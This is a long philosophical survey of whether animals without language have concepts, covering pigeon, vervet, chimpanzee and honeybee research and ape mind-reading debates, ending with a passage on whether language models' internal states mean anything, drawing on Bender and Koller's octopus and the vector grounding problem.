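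Aguilera considers a reply on their behalf, that we may have no intuitive notion of a concept apart from the theories and so cannot imagine what a theory of nonlinguistic concepts would be about. This is hard to believe. We can think of a concept as a component that a thinker can reuse in different thoughts, without referring to words, and many cognitive scientists now define a concept as a nonlinguistic representation of a class of things. But that definition does not settle the matter, because it leaves unexplained how a pigeon's representation of trees would differ from its habit of pecking at them.

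A better reply is that Chater and Heyes are asking for an explanation. Anyone who says that pigeons have concepts should be able to explain what that claim means, and it is reasonable to check whether the standard theories can help. This argument does not need to show that nonlinguistic concepts are impossible. But its conclusion holds only until someone offers a suitable account, and it depends on how well Chater and Heyes surveyed the theories.

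The survey leaves out at least one important theory, that concepts are more like small scientific theories. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat, so they seem to think that something other than appearance makes it a skunk. It would be interesting to know whether any animal thinks this way, but researchers would need a different kind of test, since this evidence comes from what children say.

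### Structure and possession

According to Aguilera, philosophers who wrote about animal concepts had barely responded to the argument by 2011, apart from a brief mention in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*. She thinks this is because they were asking what a creature must be able to do to have concepts, while theories of definitions, examples and prototypes are about how concepts are organised in creatures that have them.

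A psychologist who studies the concept of fruit starts with the word "fruit", assumes that adults have the concept and asks how they store it. Chater and Heyes noticed this and concluded that the methods of human psychology are of little use with animals, because researchers first have to find out which concepts animals have. Aguilera agrees with the observation but thinks it shows that they should have looked for possession conditions. We need these to determine whether a pigeon has a concept of a tree before we ask whether that concept is a prototype.

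She supports this view with the work of the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf. Psychologists usually assume that all concepts have the same kind of structure, but Weiskopf (2009) argues that no single kind can explain all the evidence and that people use different kinds in different contexts. In Aguilera's summary, his argument has four steps:

1. Concepts play a certain role in causing and explaining thought.
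2. We should identify concepts with whatever plays that role best.
3. Several kinds of mental structure play it, including prototypes, stored examples and small theories.
4. Concepts therefore consist of several kinds of mental structure.

A concept's role includes representing categories in thought, combining with other concepts and helping to sort things. Some of our thinking doesn't seem to depend on which structure fills that role. Suppose someone reasons that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man, and that he is therefore mortal. They might represent men by an ideal in the first premise and by a remembered example in the second, but the conclusion would still follow. Weiskopf also argues that the same memory processes store and retrieve all these kinds of concepts.

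If he is right, we can't use a theory of prototypes to determine whether a given prototype is a concept. Research on vision suggests the same, because psychologists use prototypes and stored examples to explain both how people recognise objects by sight and how they think about them. *Keeping concepts in context* points out that calling some prototypes "perceptual" and others "conceptual" would not help, because we would still have to explain the difference.

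Aguilera answers that a prototype is a concept if its owner can combine it systematically with other components, draw inferences with it, and use it when the thing it represents is absent. A pigeon that could do all this with its prototype of a tree would have a concept of a tree. These conditions make the meaning of the claim that a pigeon has such a concept clear enough for us to say what would make it false.

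Chater and Heyes could reply that appealing to possession conditions only moves the difficulty, because philosophers disagree about which conditions matter most. Aguilera acknowledges that Davidson, Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke, who started much of this discussion, all thought that conceptual thought required language. The role that Weiskopf describes also comes from studies of people, and it is not obvious what would count as an inference in a creature without language. A dog that hears a miaow and looks up into the oak may have inferred that the cat is there, or it may look at the oak out of habit whenever it hears a cat. Aguilera hopes that studies of animal behaviour, together with general findings about human concepts, will help philosophers refine their conditions, but this work was unfinished when she wrote.

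A more radical response is to stop talking about concepts. In his 2009 book *Doing without Concepts*, the philosopher Edouard Machery starts from much the same evidence as Weiskopf but concludes that prototypes, stored examples and small theories have too little in common for "concept" to be a useful scientific term. If he is right, we should stop asking whether pigeons have concepts, and also how people's concepts work. Weiskopf thinks the examples from inference and memory justify keeping the term.

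Aguilera seems right that we need possession conditions, and her proposal makes the claim about animals much clearer. But it does not support the conclusion people drew from the pigeon experiments. Herrnstein and his colleagues tested whether the birds could sort new slides, which they could do without combining anything or thinking about trees they could not see. On Aguilera's conditions, the experiments leave open whether pigeons have a concept of a tree.

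### Infants and adults

If the argument works for animals, it should work for human infants, who have no words either. Unlike adults, five-month-olds cannot follow instructions or tell an experimenter how they are sorting things. The infants who stared when one of two toys was missing may have been using a concept of number or may just have noticed that something did not fit.

Chater and Heyes could accept that claims about infants' concepts are equally unclear. They could not easily make an exception for infants because infants later learn to talk, since that shows only that infants will have concepts later. Infants also raise a further difficulty, because a child who learns the word "dog" must already be able to pick out dogs, at least roughly, to have something to attach the word to. If this ability involves a concept, then some concepts come before language. Chater and Heyes could say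 that the child begins with stimulus generalisation and acquires a concept only by learning to use the word. That is possible, but it is a substantial theory of child development and would need its own evidence.

A more serious problem is that theories of adults' concepts also face difficulties. If people stored concepts in a hierarchy of definitions, they should be quicker to confirm that a chicken is a bird than that it is an animal. Hampton reports that they are slower. Prototype theory can explain why some cases are unclear. In a 1978 study, people sorted items into 18 categories on two occasions. They were consistent about typical members, but they disagreed with one another about unusual ones and often changed their minds about them. But prototypes cannot explain everything people do with concepts. After twenty years of controversy, Machery saw little sign that philosophers and psychologists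 were coming to agree about what concepts are.

The first premise is that a claim about animal concepts needs a theory to give it a clear meaning. If the same were true of claims about people, and the theory had to be satisfactory, we could not clearly say that adults have concepts, a conclusion few people would accept.

The best reply is that words let us identify a person's concept without a theory. A psychologist can study whatever concept English speakers express with the word "fruit" and find out later what sort of thing it is. Pigeons have no words, so nobody can identify their concepts this way.

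This reply has some merit, but words are not the only way to identify a category. Rosch studied the Dani of New Guinea, who had only two colour words and none for red or blue. They still found it easier to learn categories centred on typical reds and blues than categories centred on the colours in between. Rosch could tell which groupings came naturally to the Dani from how easily they learned them, and researchers can measure ease of learning in animals too. The Dani do have a language, so the study does not show that there are concepts without language. But even according to the reply, we can talk sensibly about human concepts before we have a good theory of them, so it is fair to ask why animals should be different.

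### Starting from examples

Nicholas Shea takes this approach in *Concepts at the Interface*, a 2024 book on human concepts. He starts with examples rather than a definition, pointing to the components of the thoughts we have when deliberating, and then describes what these components do. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates this account with the concept of lavender. We can use it to reason that lavender is a purple plant, so some plants are purple. We can also imagine how lavender would look by the front door and how the bees on it would sound.

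In a commentary, Fisher asked whether a thinker must be able to do both of these things to have concepts. Shea replied in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that both abilities might be important features of human thought without being essential to concepts. Even the ability to recombine freely, which he uses to describe his examples, might turn out not to be a feature of those examples. If so, we would have been wrong about concepts, but we could correct our theory and still be talking about the same things. Similarly, people could talk about water, and make mistakes about it, long before anyone knew its chemical composition.

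Human concepts do seem to be like this. Shea thinks that a concept of cats is a temporary label in working memory that gives access to various stores of information about cats. Thinking about cats can also make someone think about poetry, so Machery (2026), in *Concepts at the Interface*, a review of Shea's book, asks what makes a mental image of a cat, but not a thought about poetry, part of the information that the label stands for. Shea may not have a complete answer, but nobody would conclude that it is meaningless to say that people have a concept of cats. The first premise therefore seems too strict.

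Chater and Heyes still have a good reply. Pointing to examples works when people agree about the examples, as they did with water in wells and rivers. Shea's examples all come from human deliberation. Before we can add a pigeon's internal state to them, we need to know how similar it must be and in what ways, and we can't learn that by pointing. Almost anything, including Hampton's freezing water, is similar to Shea's examples in some way. If we instead point to the pigeon sorting its slides and say that this is what we mean by having a concept, the claim that the pigeon has a concept is true because of how we have chosen to use the word, as it is for the behaviourist.

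Shea accepts much of this. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define in different ways. A demanding definition would require everything he describes in human thinking, including working memory and the ability to direct attention. A less demanding one might require only that a representation can combine with others in a general-purpose way, and might then apply to young children and perhaps some animals. They would have concepts in this sense, but not necessarily the powerful kinds of reasoning that people use concepts for. One definition may pick out a sharply defined natural kind, or different creatures may have more or less of each ability. Either way, Shea thinks researchers should say which abilities they mean and what those abilities explain.

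This is close to what Chater and Heyes were asking for. It lets us begin research without a finished theory, but a researcher who says that pigeons have a concept of a tree must still say which abilities this involves, since the claim may be true in one sense and false in another. The worry also remains that no experiment could show that an animal without language has these abilities. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, thinks this worry is misplaced, because an animal can show without words that it has noticed its own mistakes.

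## Tests meant to show concepts without words, 1991 to the present

Allen had been looking for evidence of concepts in animals since the late 1980s, when many biologists were again willing to talk about animals' minds but had not agreed on how to test their claims. He and the biologist Marc Hauser asked what an animal would have to do to show that it had a concept and was not just responding to how things look, sound or smell.

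Allen and Hauser begin by distinguishing recognising an X from recognising something as an X. An animal recognises Xs if it can sort them from other things by any means, including a feature that only happens to go with them. To recognise something as an X, it needs an internal representation of Xs that is separate from the features it uses to identify them.

Allen and Hauser use the example of a distributor, the part of an older petrol engine that sends current to each spark plug in turn. Someone who knows nothing about cars can learn to pick distributors out of a pile of engine parts by their shape, but we wouldn't say they have the concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do can also accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a part that only looks like one. The results with the Harvard slides don't rule out that the pigeons were like the first person. Allen and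 Hauser set aside concepts such as RED and SQUARE, which are much more closely tied to perception.

### Dead ants and dead infants

Death makes a good test case because many animals have to deal with it and it doesn't always look the same. Some ants clear out dead nestmates when they smell oleic acid. They will also carry off scraps of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and live nestmates daubed with the acid. In an ordinary nest only dead ants smell like this, so Allen and Hauser accept that the ants recognise dead nestmates. But the ants don't recognise them as dead, because only the smell affects what they do.

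People rely on many signs of death and can change their minds about what counts as one. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, we no longer treat the lack of a pulse as proof that someone is dead. Someone who had once mistaken a heavily drugged person for a corpse would look more carefully the next time. Allen and Hauser therefore suggest looking in animals for the ability to gather information from various sources and use it in various situations, and for the ability to revise what they take as evidence.

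Allen and Hauser's first proposed experiment concerns vervet monkeys in East Africa. A vervet mother recognises her infant's distress call, and she responds to a recording of it from a hidden speaker just as she would to the infant. They imagine playing her the call of her infant when it has recently died. She might respond in three ways.

| What the mother does | What it might show | What else could explain it |
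|---|---|---|
| Looks towards the speaker, as she did when the infant was alive | Nothing either way | Her response may have changed too slightly for anyone to see |
| Becomes agitated and starts to search | She is surprised, because she took the infant to be dead | She thinks the infant is nearby |
| Carries on with what she was doing | She takes the infant to be gone for good | She didn't hear the call, or was too busy to notice it |

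To interpret the second response, researchers could compare a mother who saw a leopard carry off her infant with another female who knows only that the infant is no longer around. If the call startles only the mother, she was probably surprised. But she may have thought of the infant as missing rather than dead.

Allen and Hauser think the third response would be more telling. A mother whose infant is missing does best to look for it when it calls. Young vervets are rarely apart from the group for more than an hour or two, so a mother who ignores the call several days later probably doesn't think that her infant is missing. The change would have to be quick, since any animal will gradually stop responding to a call that leads to nothing. Hauser had unpublished observations of such quick changes, but the experiment was mainly a thought experiment. Allen and Hauser also acknowledge that the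 most interesting result is that the monkey does nothing, which could happen for many reasons.

Their second experiment avoids this problem and would work with many species. Researchers give one animal a drug that makes it unconscious and weakens its vital signs, and record how its companions treat it before and after it wakes. Later they drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions treat the drugged animal as dead every time, they seem not to distinguish death from its signs. If they become more cautious, even about the new animal, but still react as usual to an animal they have seen killed, that would be the strongest evidence that they have a concept of death. If they become more cautious only about the first animal, they may have learned that this individual shams, or they may have no general idea of death.

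### Some concept or a particular concept

Allen and Hauser don't expect such experiments to show exactly what an animal's concept is, but they argue that a researcher who cannot tell whether an animal has concept C or concept D may still have good reason to say it has a concept. The vervet mother, for example, may class her infant as dead or as something else that calls for the same behaviour.

Whether a creature has any concepts is a separate question from what its concepts are about. Suppose every plausible explanation of the mother's silence involves an internal state that outlasts the sight of the leopard and changes how she responds to a sound days later. Then we can be fairly confident that she has such a state, even if we can't tell whether its content is "dead" or "gone for good".

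However, the two questions are not fully independent. In the drug experiment, the companions correct a mistake only if they were trying to pick out dead animals. If their category was "limp and unresponsive", the drugged animal belonged to it, and they have merely learned that limp animals sometimes get up. So we need at least a rough idea of what the concept is about before we can say that their change of behaviour corrects an error.

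### Noticing one's own mistakes

In his 1999 article, Allen made the correction of errors central. On his proposal, it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an organism when:

1. it can systematically tell some Xs from some other things;
2. it can detect some of the mistakes it makes in doing so;
3. it can learn to tell them apart better because it detects these mistakes.

Allen argues that an animal can't discover a mistake only from how something looks to it at that moment, because that appearance is what misled it. It must compare its response with some internal standard that represents the world independently of what it is perceiving.

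The toy pigeon from the photograph experiments shows why the second condition must be applied carefully. It learned from a kind of error, the difference between the outcome it got and the outcome its weights predicted, but that error was about food. Nothing in the model compared a slide with a standard for trees, and without the food there would have been no error to learn from. A better test would be whether an animal can tell it has made a mistake before anyone rewards or punishes it.

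*Studies of Primate Metacognition*, by Englund and Beran, reviews several experiments of this kind. In one series, rhesus monkeys classified boxes of pixels as dense or sparse and could skip any trial. They tended to skip the hardest ones, but they might simply have learned that boxes of middling density often led to a penalty.

In a version from 2006, the experimenters therefore withheld all feedback until the end of a block of trials and then gave it out of order. A monkey that got the first and fourth trials right, got the second wrong and skipped the third would receive two food pellets in a row, then a timeout for its mistake, and nothing for the skipped trial. The monkeys could hardly have worked out which response had earned which result, but they still skipped some trials and not others. Sometimes they skipped densities they were good at classifying and attempted ones they were bad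 at, which would be strange if they were following the past rewards for each density. Englund and Beran conclude that the monkeys were relying on how difficult a trial seemed to them.

Another experiment comes closer to Allen's second condition. Chimpanzees answered questions on a computer, some of which tested their memory and some of which had them match photographs with symbols they had learned. A correct answer produced food at another spot a few seconds later, but the chimpanzee got the food only if it was already waiting there. Leaving early after a wrong answer was wasted effort. The chimpanzees left early more often when they had answered correctly, even though they had not yet received any feedback from the computer.

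Chimpanzees also seem to keep track of their own impulsiveness. In a 2007 study, food piled up within reach of four chimpanzees for as long as they resisted taking it. Three of them played with toys more than they did when the food piled up out of reach, as if to distract themselves from the temptation.

These results are impressive, but none of them fully meets Allen's conditions. Doubting an answer is not quite the same as detecting an error, and the experiments don't show that noticing mistakes made the animals better at telling one kind of thing from another. The monkeys were sorting by density, which seems more like RED than TREE. Chimpanzees that have learned to match symbols with photographs are also not the best example of creatures without language.

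Englund and Beran doubt that anyone can currently know whether animals represent their mental states as mental states. Allen's account may not require this, because an animal that compares "this is a dog" with "this is not a dog" could notice the conflict without thinking about its own thoughts, as Carruthers suggested when he explained surprise.

Wild vervets may fit the conditions better. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the young sometimes give a call for the wrong animal but improve with age. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks Allen's conditions make better sense of vervets than Davidson's do. It would help to know whether the young improve because they notice their own mistakes or because they give up calls that adults ignore, much as a pigeon stops pecking at pictures that never bring food.

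### Whether Allen's proposal is empirical

Allen presents his proposal as empirical. He says that the conditions are evidence of having a concept, not a definition of it. He compares them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is a good reason to suspect murder but isn't part of the definition of murder.

Parellada objects that the comparison fails. We can see why bloody socks are evidence of murder because we already know what murder is. Without already knowing what an animal concept is, we can't check whether detecting errors tends to go with having one. Experiments can show whether an animal meets each of the three conditions, but not that an animal that meets them has a concept. That claim is a proposal about how to use the word "concept", and Davidson could accept every observation of vervets and still reject it.

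Parellada seems right about this, but the objection does little to weaken Allen's proposal. Chater and Heyes complained that nobody had said what it would mean for an animal without language to have a concept. A conceptual proposal, rather than more data, is the right kind of answer, and Allen's may be a good one if it leads to useful experiments. Allen (1995) had recommended this attitude in *Intentionality*, arguing that cognitive scientists could sidestep disputes about whether it is appropriate to attribute thoughts to animals by treating philosophical theories as starting points for research.

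It is harder to tell whether an animal keeps the same concept when it learns. Allen's third condition assumes that it does, and that the animal gets better at applying that concept. Suppose an animal that used to approach foxes at dusk now avoids them. It may have improved its use of a concept of dogs, or it may have replaced a concept of dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk with a new one. In *Animal concepts*, a commentary on Millikan, Allen (1998) asked what evidence could bear on the claim that a concept keeps its meaning while the animal's dispositions change, a question his own proposal also needs to answer.

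### Recombining thoughts

Another way to test for concepts is to see whether a creature can combine the same components in new ways. In a 1982 book, Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, which holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. The hungry dog and the sleeping cat in the first section were an example. Evans made an exception for properties that don't suit a subject, so the constraint doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is hungry.

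The constraint is a sign that thoughts have parts. A thinker with concepts of three animals and four properties can have twelve simple thoughts by combining those seven concepts. A creature with twelve separate responses might behave as the thinker does in all twelve situations. But if it learned about a fourth animal, it would need four more responses, while the thinker would need only one more concept.

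It is hard to show that any animal meets Evans's condition. In 2009, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed a weaker one, on which a creature has concepts if it can recombine the parts of its thoughts into many, though perhaps not all, of the thoughts those parts allow, and can do so without being directly confronted with what those thoughts are about. The second requirement excludes creatures like the frog, whose state for "food there now" occurs only when something small and dark moves past. On Camp's view, a creature can meet both requirements without language.

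Honeybees make a good test because their signals have parts. A forager that has found food returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance on the comb. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of each waggling run indicates the distance. A bee that can follow a dance for food 300 metres to the north and another for food 900 metres to the east can also follow one for food 900 metres to the north. Bees also dance for water and possible nest sites, so they can combine a place with more than one kind of thing.

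This isn't enough for Evans. Bees recognise flowers, nestmates and some of their enemies, but no known behaviour would show that a bee was thinking of a hornet 900 metres to the north. The parts seem to combine only in a few fixed ways.

The result is less clear on Camp's condition. A bee that follows a dance is responding to food it can't see or smell at its source, and in that sense its state does not depend on what it represents. But the dance might work only as a flying instruction, like "go north for 900 metres". The bee would then be following the instruction without representing its destination.

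An experiment that philosophers have often cited seemed to show that bees do more than this. In the early 1980s, James Gould trained foragers to visit a boat on a lake and found that few other bees followed their dances to it, but many more came when the boat was near the far shore. One explanation was that the bees worked out which location the dance indicated and rejected it if there could be no flowers there. But Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008), in *Honeybees do not reject dances for ‘implausible’ locations*, reconsidered the evidence and found that bees don't reject such dances.

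Better evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*. They caught bees that had just followed a dance and were leaving the hive, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. A bee that had learned only a direction and a distance should fly that course from the release site and search where it ended. The bees did at first fly in roughly the direction the dance had indicated, but the release site affected their flights, and their searches leaned towards the real location of the food. They seem to have used the dance to locate the food on some kind of map, which they could use from a new starting point.

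Bees therefore plausibly meet part of Camp's condition. They can combine directions, distances and a few kinds of target, and they can use the result when neither the dance nor the food is present, though they use it mostly to reach the place. There is little sign that a bee can consider a place without a dance or a recent trip to prompt it, or draw varied conclusions about what is there. Whether that is enough depends on how much freedom from the stimulus Camp's condition requires, and the condition probably has no sharp boundary.

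### What apes know about what others see

The longest dispute over a particular animal concept began in 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Much of the later research has focused on seeing, which looks like one of the simplest mental states to attribute.

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) explains what a concept of seeing would be. She describes two chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al may judge that Bert can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between Bert and the predator. If Al has the concept of seeing, he treats Bert's seeing as a fact distinct from these conditions, which he infers from them and which explains why Bert runs away. In Allen and Hauser's terms, Al would then be recognising Bert's state as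 seeing. Heyes reviewed twenty years of research on imitation, deception and other behaviour in primates and found no result that required this kind of explanation.

Two years later, Brian Hare and his colleagues reported an experiment that changed many researchers' minds. They put a dominant chimpanzee and a subordinate one in rooms on opposite sides of a third room with two pieces of food in it. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one of them from the dominant. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food it wants, so the subordinate does best to go for the hidden piece. The experimenters gave the subordinate a short head start, so it had to choose before it could react to the dominant's approach. Subordinates got more of the food that only they could see. They showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent, so they were not just keeping close to barriers.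 Another laboratory failed to repeat the main result, but a later study found it again.

The subordinate might have reasoned that the dominant couldn't see the food and so wouldn't go for it. Or it might not have thought about what the dominant saw, and just expected the dominant to go for food in its line of gaze, the straight, unobstructed line from the dominant's eyes to an object.

This alternative is hard to exclude. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, describes how the philosopher Robert Lurz constructs such alternatives:

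1. Start with the claim that an ape predicts another's behaviour by attributing a mental state to it.
2. Note that the ape must have some observable grounds for attributing this state.
3. Suppose instead that the ape predicts the behaviour directly from these grounds.

The new explanation makes the same predictions as the old one but leaves out the mental state. Researchers call this the logical problem.

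Heyes suggested a test that would avoid this problem. An ape would try on two pairs of goggles that look different from the outside and discover that it can see through only one pair. Researchers would then test whether the ape expects a person wearing the opaque pair to be unable to see. The ape would never have seen anyone wear these goggles, so it could not have learned a rule about how people act in them.

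In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and his colleagues ran a version of this test with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. The apes then watched a person go behind the barrier while an object was moved away. Before the person searched, the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look at the place where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected a mistaken search there, while the other apes did not. The apes used their own experience to predict what someone else would do. But Lurz had already argued that designs like Heyes's don't solve the logical problem, because an ape could learn from its own experience which things block a line of gaze.

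### Lurz's fake bananas

Lurz concluded that a good test should concern how things look to another animal, since two animals can have an equally clear line of gaze to the same thing even when it looks different to each. His most detailed proposal again uses a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee.

First, both animals learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake. The subordinate sees that the dominant takes any yellow banana it can see and reach, but leaves the orange ones. Next, the subordinate alone learns about two transparent barriers. The clear one doesn't change how colours look, while the red one makes yellow things behind it look orange. The subordinate learns this from toys and other objects, and never sees a banana behind a barrier.

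In the test, a yellow banana is on the subordinate's side of the red barrier and an orange one is on its side of the clear barrier. The dominant has a line of gaze to both. A subordinate that relies only on line of gaze should expect the dominant to come for the yellow banana, so it should stay away. A subordinate that understands how things look to others should expect the dominant to mistake the yellow banana for a fake, so it should take that banana.

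Buckner argues that this design doesn't solve the problem either. To work out how a banana looks to someone else, an ape would have to consider the colours of the banana and the barrier as well as line of gaze, and all of these are observable. So a sceptic can suppose that the subordinate groups a yellow thing behind a red barrier with an orange thing in the open, because both at first seem to offer the same opportunities for action. Having seen what the dominant does about orange bananas in the open, the subordinate could then predict that it will do the same about a yellow one behind the red barrier, without thinking about how anything looks to the dominant.

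Extra controls won't remove this alternative, because an ape that learns how a barrier changes the way things look must also learn how the barrier changes what the ape seems able to do with them.

One might reply that an ape able to group such different situations together would already have something very like a concept of looking orange. That seems fair, but the same reply could have been made about the earlier experiments. Chimpanzees follow gaze across different body positions and types of barrier, and they take account of whether the gaze ends at anything worth looking at. This could already be called a concept of seeing.

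### Unsettled criteria for representation

Buckner concludes that better experiments alone can't end the dispute, because researchers haven't agreed on what it takes to represent a mental state. The same problem arises for concepts of ordinary things. People recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure, so Lurz's method would also show that nobody needs a concept of a cow. This is the distance problem for theories of content, and a sceptic about apes has to explain why it should count against apes but not humans.

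Answers vary widely. On some versions of teleosemantics, even a state that responded rigidly to line of gaze could represent seeing, since line of gaze matters to a chimpanzee only because what others see affects what they do. By this standard, Hare's experiment was enough. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli, who are sceptical about the existing evidence, suggest that an animal would have to discover a hidden similarity between situations that look quite different. Lurz requires the animal to understand that things can look different from how they are. Buckner points out that people rarely need to attribute illusions to one another in everyday life, so this requirement seems very demanding for an ape.

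Buckner's own proposal develops an idea Dretske published in 1986. We should ask what an animal's learning is leading towards, as well as what its internal state responds to now. The state represents seeing if the animal can learn new signs of seeing, stop relying on signs that mislead it, and combine what it has learned from different signs. The animal need not do this perfectly. Even university students who are good at algebra can misjudge whether an equation is valid because of the spacing between its symbols, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept of equality.

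The proposal is much like Allen's, since both depend on the correction of errors. Because experimenters can observe how an animal learns, it also partly answers Chater and Heyes's complaint that teleological theories depend on what natural selection would have done in circumstances no one can observe.

Buckner suggests several experiments. One would test whether apes can learn that a blind companion's gaze is no threat. Another would separate the two pieces of information that a subordinate needs to steal food safely. The subordinate would see only the barriers from one place and only the food from another, and would never see the dominant's eyes. If it still chose the safe piece, it must have combined the two views, and it would be hard to argue that it had simply perceived a line of gaze.

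A sceptic could accept all this and say that the ape's learning leads only towards a better grasp of line of gaze. Buckner replies that chimpanzees have no need to track line of gaze for its own sake. He grants that a similar reply would fail when wild chimpanzees choose stones of suitable weight for cracking nuts. Povinelli thinks that they represent only the effort of lifting a stone. Effort does matter to a chimpanzee for its own sake, so the sceptic's explanation remains serious here.

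However, an appeal to needs may not favour seeing as clearly as Buckner thinks. A subordinate most needs to know whether the dominant will attack, so its learning may lead towards a prediction about behaviour, such as "the dominant will go for that piece". That suggestion is less plausible if the ape uses the same information for several purposes, such as stealing food, courting a female in secret and finding out what has alarmed another ape. No single prediction about behaviour covers all of these, but what others see is relevant to each.

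Even then, the ape's concept might not be quite the same as ours. If the ape avoids food that the dominant could hear it taking, as well as food that the dominant could see, it may be tracking what the dominant notices. Its concept would still apply to other minds, but it would be broader than "seeing".

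## What theories of content say about language models, 2020 to 2026

Unlike an ape, which can see the other animals whose minds it may be thinking about, a language model trained only on text has never encountered a dog, a tree or another mind. Some researchers think this prevents it from thinking about any of them. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. According to the summary in Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they used "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. They used "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They thought no amount of text could teach a system what lies outside language, because text supplies only form.

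### The octopus and the Chinese room

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing which signals usually follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus replies sensibly, although it has never been able to connect that signal with a coconut. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus does not know what its messages mean, and that a language model is in the same position.

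Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that Bender and Koller's argument closely resembles the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for responding to Chinese characters. The written answers are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that running the right program could never be enough for understanding, so he thought that adding a camera to the computer would not help. But Bender and Koller objected to what the system learns from. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that this objection has much less force against models that also learn from images.

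Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when an islander asked for something like instructions for building a coconut catapult. Language models answer such questions well, so the prediction failed. The argument about meaning can still hold, because we can imagine an octopus that the islanders never find out and still doubt that its signals are about coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They have no firm opinion on whether it would succeed, and recommend checking the conditions that theories of representation set.

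Suppose a language model has an internal state that becomes active whenever the text it is processing concerns dogs, whether the text mentions spaniels, barking or "chien". The state helps produce the sentence "Dogs are mammals". Is the state about dogs, and does the word "dogs" in the model's sentence refer to them?

### The vector grounding problem

A language model converts pieces of text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and calculates with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how these vectors could be about anything in the world, apart from the meanings people read into them. They adapt the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one unknown string of characters would only lead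 to more of them.

Researchers use "grounding" for several things, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate with the example of a dog:

- Referential grounding connects a representation of dogs with actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of how dogs look, sound or feel.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words or concepts, such as PET and FURRY.
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they make sure that they are using "dog" in the same way.
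- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem of Harnad's dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. A stored image of a dog, for example, is just more numbers until something makes it represent a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the kind of grounding that matters but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Rhee thinks the usual metaphor of a word "hooking onto" a thing leaves too much out. On Rhee's view, referring to dogs also involves telling them from other things, accepting corrections and keeping track of them through a conversation.

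### Conceptual role

Some researchers deny that a model needs referential grounding to have meanings. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rely on conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and uses that connects one concept with others. For "dog", the argument would run:

1. What a concept means depends on how it is related to other concepts.
2. The model's state for dogs is related to its states for wolves, pets and barking in roughly the way that the human concept DOG is related to WOLF, PET and BARKING.
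3. The state therefore captures at least part of what "dog" means.

Piantadosi and Hill hold that whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so nobody can work it out from the model's design, its training data or the task it was trained on. If they are right, Bender and Koller cannot settle the question by considering how a model is trained. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. "If" and "unicorn" are plausible examples.

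The main objection is that one pattern of relations can fit several subjects. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the point with "and". Anyone who accepts "A and B" can infer each part, and anyone who accepts both parts can infer "A and B". An electronic switch whose output is on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but it may just be part of an electrical panel and mean nothing. Similarly, "an animal that people keep as a pet" fits cats as well as dogs. Adding "and that barks" excludes cats only if the state for barking is already about barking, and explaining how it is about barking raises the same problem.

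Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that conceptual role may be enough for "and", which does not stand for a thing in the world as "dog" does. A defender of conceptual role theory could extend the role to include perception and action, since people apply DOG when they see a dog and use the concept when deciding whether to cross the road. A model trained only on text lacks that part of the role. Piantadosi and Hill's claim that such models capture important aspects of meaning is therefore more plausible than the claim that they capture all of it.

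### Information and selection history

Coelho Mollo and Millière instead apply the theories of content that philosophers developed for animals. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A state must carry information about a thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who wrote about dogs had usually dealt with dogs or learned about them from someone who had, so their text carries information about dogs. Most of us can think about enriched uranium only because of a similar chain of testimony.

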